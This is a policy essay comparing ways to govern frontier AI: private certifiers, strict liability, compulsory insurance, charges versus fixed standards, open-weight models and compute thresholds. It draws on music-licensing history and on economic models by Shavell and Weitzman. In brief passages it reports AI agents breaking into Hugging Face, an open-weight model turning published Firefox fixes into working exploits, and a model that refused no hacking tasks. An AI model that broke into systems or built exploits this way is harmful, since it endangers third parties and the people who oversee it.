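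Ball also doubts that courts would set good standards. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they set few precedents, and judges and juries seldom know much about AI. Victims also tend to sue whichever company has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone in the United States, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if the start-up was more to blame.

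Private certifiers could instead hire specialists and change their standards quickly. Ball wants several of them, so that competition keeps costs down and each can try different methods, including audits by AI. One might specialise in downloadable models and another in robotics. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would also rely on independent verification organisations, so private checking has support in Congress. Congress seems less willing to protect developers from lawsuits. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. The SAFE AI Act draft would also extend liability.

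### Why certifiers might be lenient

A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one, and certifiers have a reason to relax their standards to attract business. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky mortgage securities also paid the agencies to rate them.

Ball would make it risky for developers to use a lenient certifier. If the commission closed down a certifier, every developer it had certified would lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore want to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

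Whether this works depends on how likely the commission is to act. Suppose that satisfying a strict certifier costs a developer $30 million a year, satisfying a lenient one costs $10 million, and protection from lawsuits is worth $200 million. The developer saves $20 million a year by choosing the lenient certifier.

| Yearly chance that the commission closes the lenient certifier | Expected loss of protection | Cheaper choice |
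|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4 million | Lenient certifier |
| 10% | $20 million | Neither |
| 20% | $40 million | Strict certifier |

Ball calls the penalty blunt and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. But the more rarely the commission uses it, the less risk a developer takes by choosing a lenient certifier. The small size of the industry also makes the penalty harder to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a popular certifier might cover half of them, and closing it would expose those companies to lawsuits all at once. Officials who worry about competition with China, as Ball does, would hesitate to do that.

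The commission would also struggle to identify a lenient certifier before something went wrong. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by the number of harmful incidents among their clients. That could work for fraud, which happens often enough to count, but a certifier that overlooked a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster could have a perfect record for decades. To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many come from the industry. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but certifiers would still depend on AI companies for business.

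### Compulsory insurance

Other scholars would keep developers liable and require them to carry insurance. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability, under which certain developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Because a company cannot pay more than it owns, it has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount, so Weil wants developers of dangerous systems to carry insurance. He would also let courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. If an accident revealed that a developer had taken a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 billion in damage, a court could add $100 million to the award.

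Insurance would turn such risks into a yearly cost. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. An insurer that adds 30% for its costs and profit would charge $13 million. Safeguards that halved the risk would save the developer $6.5 million a year in premiums, giving it a reason to spend up to that much on them. Unlike Ball's certifiers, the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the danger, so it would want to inspect the developer.

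Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as its model. Since 1957 American law has limited what the nuclear industry can owe after an accident. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a large accident they all contribute to a shared pool. Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit, require them to insure against that liability, and shield other companies from such claims. In a companion paper he proposes that the government cover losses too large for private insurers and charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk.

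The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and a real insurer would struggle to replace it with a sound estimate. Car insurers can study millions of accidents, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Insurers often respond to such uncertainty by charging high premiums or refusing to sell. Ball describes how American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment had trouble finding affordable insurance in the 1980s, when nobody could predict what courts would award. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

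If insurance were compulsory, a developer could not legally release a model that no insurer would cover. Insurers would then decide which models reached the public, much as a federal commission has decided since 1927 which stations may broadcast.

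## Which features work for AI dangers and which do not

Insurance premiums put a price on danger, much as royalties put a price on using a song. Royalties settled the disputes over piano rolls, radio and cable television partly because six conditions held, including that money could repair the harm and that someone could count the uses. Everyday AI harms such as fraud meet several of these conditions, but a catastrophe would meet few.

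### Harm that money cannot repair

If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, its developer can pay for the repairs and lost business. Courts also award money for injuries and deaths. Weil therefore argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main way of governing AI, not just a "gap-filler" until regulators act. He explains in *The limits of liability* (2024) that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while other people bear most of the risk without having a choice. Making developers pay for harm gives them a reason to prevent it.

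In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) identified four considerations that help decide when the threat of lawsuits is enough and when the government should set safety rules. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an AI catastrophe.

| Consideration | Lawsuits work better when | An AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company understands the danger better than officials do | Developers know their models, but governments may know more about weapons and attackers |
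| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | No developer could |
| Chance of being sued | Victims can tell who harmed them | A copied or altered model may be hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts seldom have to act | Lawsuits are cheaper, because inspections cost money every year |

Shavell concluded that lawsuits suit typical accidents, while the government should directly restrict activities that create serious dangers to health or the environment. The ability to pay matters most for AI. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why with a short formula. Society wants to keep down the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. A company that fears only lawsuits instead tries to keep down

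**x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)**

Here x is what the company spends on precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident after that spending, and q is the chance that victims sue. The last term is the smaller of the harm, h, and the company's assets, y.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. Even if the victims are certain to sue, the developer can pay no more than $50 billion, so its expected payment is at most $500 million. Safeguards that cost $2 billion and halved the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. But they would reduce the developer's expected payment by at most $250 million, so the threat of lawsuits would not make them worth buying.

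| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm at a 1% chance | Most the developer expects to pay | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 100% |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.5% |

Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large to compensate, which is why he wants extra damages after near misses. If near misses were ten times as likely as the catastrophe, and a court could take everything the developer owned after a near miss, the developer's expected payment would rise to about $5 billion. This would be a much stronger incentive, but still only a twentieth of the expected harm. Weil also acknowledges that the method fails for disasters that are unlikely to come with any warning.

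In *Liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) lists other ways to deal with companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, including minimum asset requirements, criminal penalties and safety rules. Requiring a company to hold $10 trillion in assets would amount to a ban. A safety rule works regardless of the company's wealth, if someone enforces it.

Rules and liability can also work together. In Shavell's model, officials cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so they set one standard for all, and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. But if companies can pay for only a tiny part of the harm, liability gives them no reason to do more than the standard requires. Liability is therefore useful against AI fraud and ordinary break-ins, but protection against a $10 trillion disaster would have to come almost entirely from the rules.

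### Charging for risk or limiting it

A regulator could charge developers before any accident happens, according to how much risk they create, or it could require a fixed level of safety. Radio stations are subject to both a price and fixed requirements, since they pay for songs and must stay within set limits on frequency and power.

The economist Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each method is better. If the regulator knew every cost and benefit, both could produce the same result. But suppose precautions turn out to cost more than it expected. Under a charge, companies take fewer precautions and pay the charge instead. Under a fixed requirement, they take the required precautions and bear the extra cost. Weitzman's formula compares the results:

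**Average advantage of a charge = σ² × (C″ + B″) ÷ (2 × C″²)**

σ is the typical error in the regulator's estimate of what one more unit of precaution costs. C″ is how much more each further unit costs than the one before. B″ is the change in benefit from one unit to the next, and it is negative because early precautions do the most good.

Suppose the cost estimate is typically wrong by $10 and each further unit costs $1 more than the one before. A charge will then typically produce about 10 units too many or too few. If each further unit brings 50 cents less benefit than the one before, the charge is better than the fixed requirement by $25 on average. If each brings $4 less, the fixed requirement is better by $150 on average, because missing the target does much more damage.

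Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight might attract too few aircraft, which would be a disaster. Protecting a dangerous model from theft may be similar. If security is slightly too weak to stop the thieves, they could take the whole model, so a fixed security standard makes more sense than a fee for weak security.

The case for a charge is stronger for fraud, because losses tend to grow gradually and a developer may know cheaper ways to reduce them than officials do. A charge also works better when there are many companies with different costs, because those that can reduce risk cheaply will do more. This advantage is smaller in frontier AI, which has only a few developers with similar technology. A fixed standard is difficult mainly because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Even so, Weitzman thought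 that planners who were unsure of the curves would often prefer fixed quantities, to avoid "very bad planning mistakes".

### Risks nobody can count

Either method requires a regulator to measure something. ASCAP could survey what radio stations played, and cable operators knew which stations they carried. Regulators can count some things about AI, such as security incidents or the hacking tasks a model completes. These counts are rough, but so was ASCAP's measure of what each song was worth, and the industry accepted it.

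However, ASCAP was estimating something that had already happened, while a regulator who wants to price a catastrophe has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the chance is 1% a year, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90%. If it is 0.1% a year, the probability is about 99%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about which estimate is right, even though the first implies ten times the expected harm of the second.

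Capability tests help, but they do not give the missing probability of harm. A model that can break into a simulated network might fail against a company with good defences, and the damage also depends on who uses the model. Test results are a better basis for a rule such as "do not release this model without stronger safeguards" than for setting a charge in dollars.

### Nobody to bargain for the people at risk

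Developers are few enough to negotiate as a group, but the people they might harm include almost everyone, and no collecting society represents them. Spread over about 8 billion people, the $100 billion of expected harm in the example comes to $12.50 each. Hardly anyone would spend an afternoon negotiating over that amount.

Governments are the obvious substitute. Legislators answer to voters, and a state's attorney general can sue on behalf of its residents, as California's has done. But governments also want AI for economic growth and military power. A songwriters' society that gave away its members' work to help the radio industry would soon lose those members, whereas citizens who think their government has accepted too much risk cannot join a different one, and people in other countries have no vote.

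Developers also do not need the public's consent in the way that radio stations needed ASCAP's consent to play its popular songs. Stations that rejected ASCAP's price in 1941 had to find other music. A person who objects to a developer's risks can stop using its chatbot, but is still just as exposed to a virus that someone else designs with it.

Developers do need some things that governments control, such as public contracts and building permits for data centres, and governments could use these as bargaining chips. Doing so on a large scale would be politically difficult. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think a moratorium on building data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. Governments' leverage may also shrink as their own work comes to depend on AI.

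### Rivals abroad and downloadable models

In the older disputes, each side feared what a court or legislature might take away. Developers today could lose the right to sell a model, and the public could lose its benefits, so both have reasons to compromise. But a national government has less power over developers abroad. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term risk of a catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. Weil warns that strict liability could drive developers to other countries, and that victims may struggle to collect damages from a company with few assets in the victims' country. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments.

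A government can still set conditions for selling in its market, as the European Union does. That works well against a foreign company with paying customers but poorly against open-weight models, whose developers publish their internal numbers so that anyone can download, run and change them. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Closing Napster had a similar weakness, because its users moved to networks that no company controlled.

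Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, although the gap depends on the measure:

- Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
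- The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability from January to May 2026.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that in early December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Safeguards on these models can be weak even before anyone removes them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

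If the United States blocked a model because of its hacking ability, criminals might therefore download an equally capable one within months. This is a serious objection to relying on national rules alone, but it does not make them useless. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a few months could be enough to repair the most important systems. If Chinese developers depend on training their models on the answers of American models, as American officials allege, holding back an American model would also slow those developers down.

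But a delay helps only if people use it. An October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to find the flaws and build working attacks before users received the updates.

### Rules tied to one measure

The price of a piano roll licence was easy to apply because what counted as a roll did not change. Safety laws have instead tried to identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and an American order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26.

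Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that these thresholds are based on the assumption that developers improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. Developers have since made large gains by training models to reason and letting them compute for longer before they answer, so a model below a threshold can be more capable than one above it.

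Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. In 2025, Ball put this improvement at around 400% a year, which would make training five times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need 2 × 10^25 a year later and 4 × 10^24 the year after that, which is below even the European threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper computing would let small companies with unremarkable models exceed the compute thresholds.

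Computation still has advantages as a measure. A regulator can estimate it before anyone tests the model, and Caputo credits the thresholds with keeping the burden on a few large companies. European law also lets the Commission update its threshold or designate a model below it. Thresholds are reasonable for deciding which developers to examine first, but a law that relies on them alone could end up like the 1992 levy on digital recorders, which Winter and Bullock cite as a warning.

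### What carries over

Five features of the older regimes could still help, although none would work for AI in quite the same way.

**Continued operation in return for duties.** Cable operators could keep carrying distant stations as long as they filed reports and paid. An AI developer could keep training and selling models as long as it protected them from theft, gave outside evaluators access and fixed the problems the evaluators found. Companies have a reason to cooperate under this arrangement because they do not have to close while officials perfect the rules.

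The arrangement would fail if developers were allowed to make up for missed duties later. A cable company can make up for paying three months late by adding interest, but a developer that tests a model three months after publishing it cannot get the copies back. The regulator would therefore need the power to stop a release immediately. The duties would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally.

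**A standing body can revise the terms.** The Copyright Royalty Board can change royalty rates without a new act of Congress. An AI safety board could similarly revise tests and security standards, perhaps every six months, with emergency powers to act between revisions. Winter and Bullock recommend building this capacity now, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

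Delay would be a problem for an AI board. Webcasters waited from 1998 to 2002 for their first rate, and after a similar wait the board would be making rules for models that developers had long since replaced. Royalty judges hear from copyright owners and users, who each have a reason to expose the other's weak evidence, but an AI board would get much of its evidence from developers alone unless it had its own technical staff or paid outside groups to challenge them.

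**Antitrust supervision of industry bodies.** ASCAP can set one price for thousands of songwriters because a court supervises it. AI developers also have reasons to cooperate, for example to warn one another about new ways to defeat safeguards. Ball notes that sharing safety information directly could break antitrust law, and proposes that a government or private body act as an intermediary. A consent decree like ASCAP's could allow the exchange, require the body to admit every qualified developer, and forbid discussion of prices.

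Agreements to delay dangerous models would be harder to supervise. Such an agreement might protect the public, but it would also restrict competition, and large developers could choose safety standards that only they could afford. A judge can compare ASCAP's fee with those of other music licences, but would have few comparable agreements to help decide whether a six-month delay is reasonable.

**Mandatory reporting.** The 1909 Act let songwriters demand sworn monthly reports of how many rolls a manufacturer had made. A regulator could require AI developers to report security failures, test results and near misses, so that companies could learn from each other's accidents. The regulator would have to keep some details secret, since a full account of how a model got around its safeguards could help someone reproduce the failure.

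A songwriter who suspected a false report could look for unreported rolls in the shops, but a near miss inside an AI company may leave no trace outside it. The regulator would therefore need inspectors and protection for employees who speak up. Weil's proposed extra damages for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them rather than report them. One solution would be to reduce the damages for companies that report promptly.

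A harsher default could push AI developers to accept inspection. Piano roll makers accepted a royalty partly because Congress might otherwise have given music publishers complete control. Similarly, the law could forbid the release of the most capable models without individual approval, and offer a quicker route to developers that accept inspection. The threat would have to be the loss of permission to operate, because larger fines or damages after a disaster would add almost no deterrent for a developer that the disaster would bankrupt anyway.

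A threat to block a company works only if the government would carry it out. If officials fear that blocking a domestic company will help a Chinese one, developers can refuse the bargain and expect to keep operating. An agreement among the countries with leading developers would make the threat more believable, though it would not bring back models people had already downloaded.

### Negotiation and capture

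Supporters of negotiation argue that other approaches are unlikely to work. Developers know the most about their systems, so rules they help write are more likely to be practical. Ball considers absolute control of AI development unachievable and wants governments to aim for "a modicum of order". Winter and Bullock argue that even people who favour much stricter rules should support building government capacity first, because an international ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They also warn that unprepared officials could later regulate in a panic.

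Critics answer that companies that help write their own rules will favor themselves, a problem known as regulatory capture. Flexible regulation can make capture easier. Weitzman remarked that an agency able to adjust a price might be more likely to give in to special interests than a legislature that sets a quantity. The danger is greater for AI than it was for music, because ASCAP could object when broadcasters wanted an easy deal, but nobody with comparable knowledge and money bargains for the people an AI catastrophe would harm.

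Winter and Bullock's approach is vulnerable to this criticism, because developers can happily accept a government that prepares to regulate and never does. They say that binding rules may become necessary once serious dangers appear, but they don't say who would decide that such dangers had appeared. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months after Winter and Bullock published their essay.

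Negotiation is easiest to defend when it concerns how to meet a safety standard. Developers may well know the best way to test a model or protect it from theft. Their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear, and they profit from setting the limit on risk too high. A legislature could set that limit and let the standing body negotiate the methods. The negotiated terms could expire on a fixed date, so that developers would have to defend them again in public.
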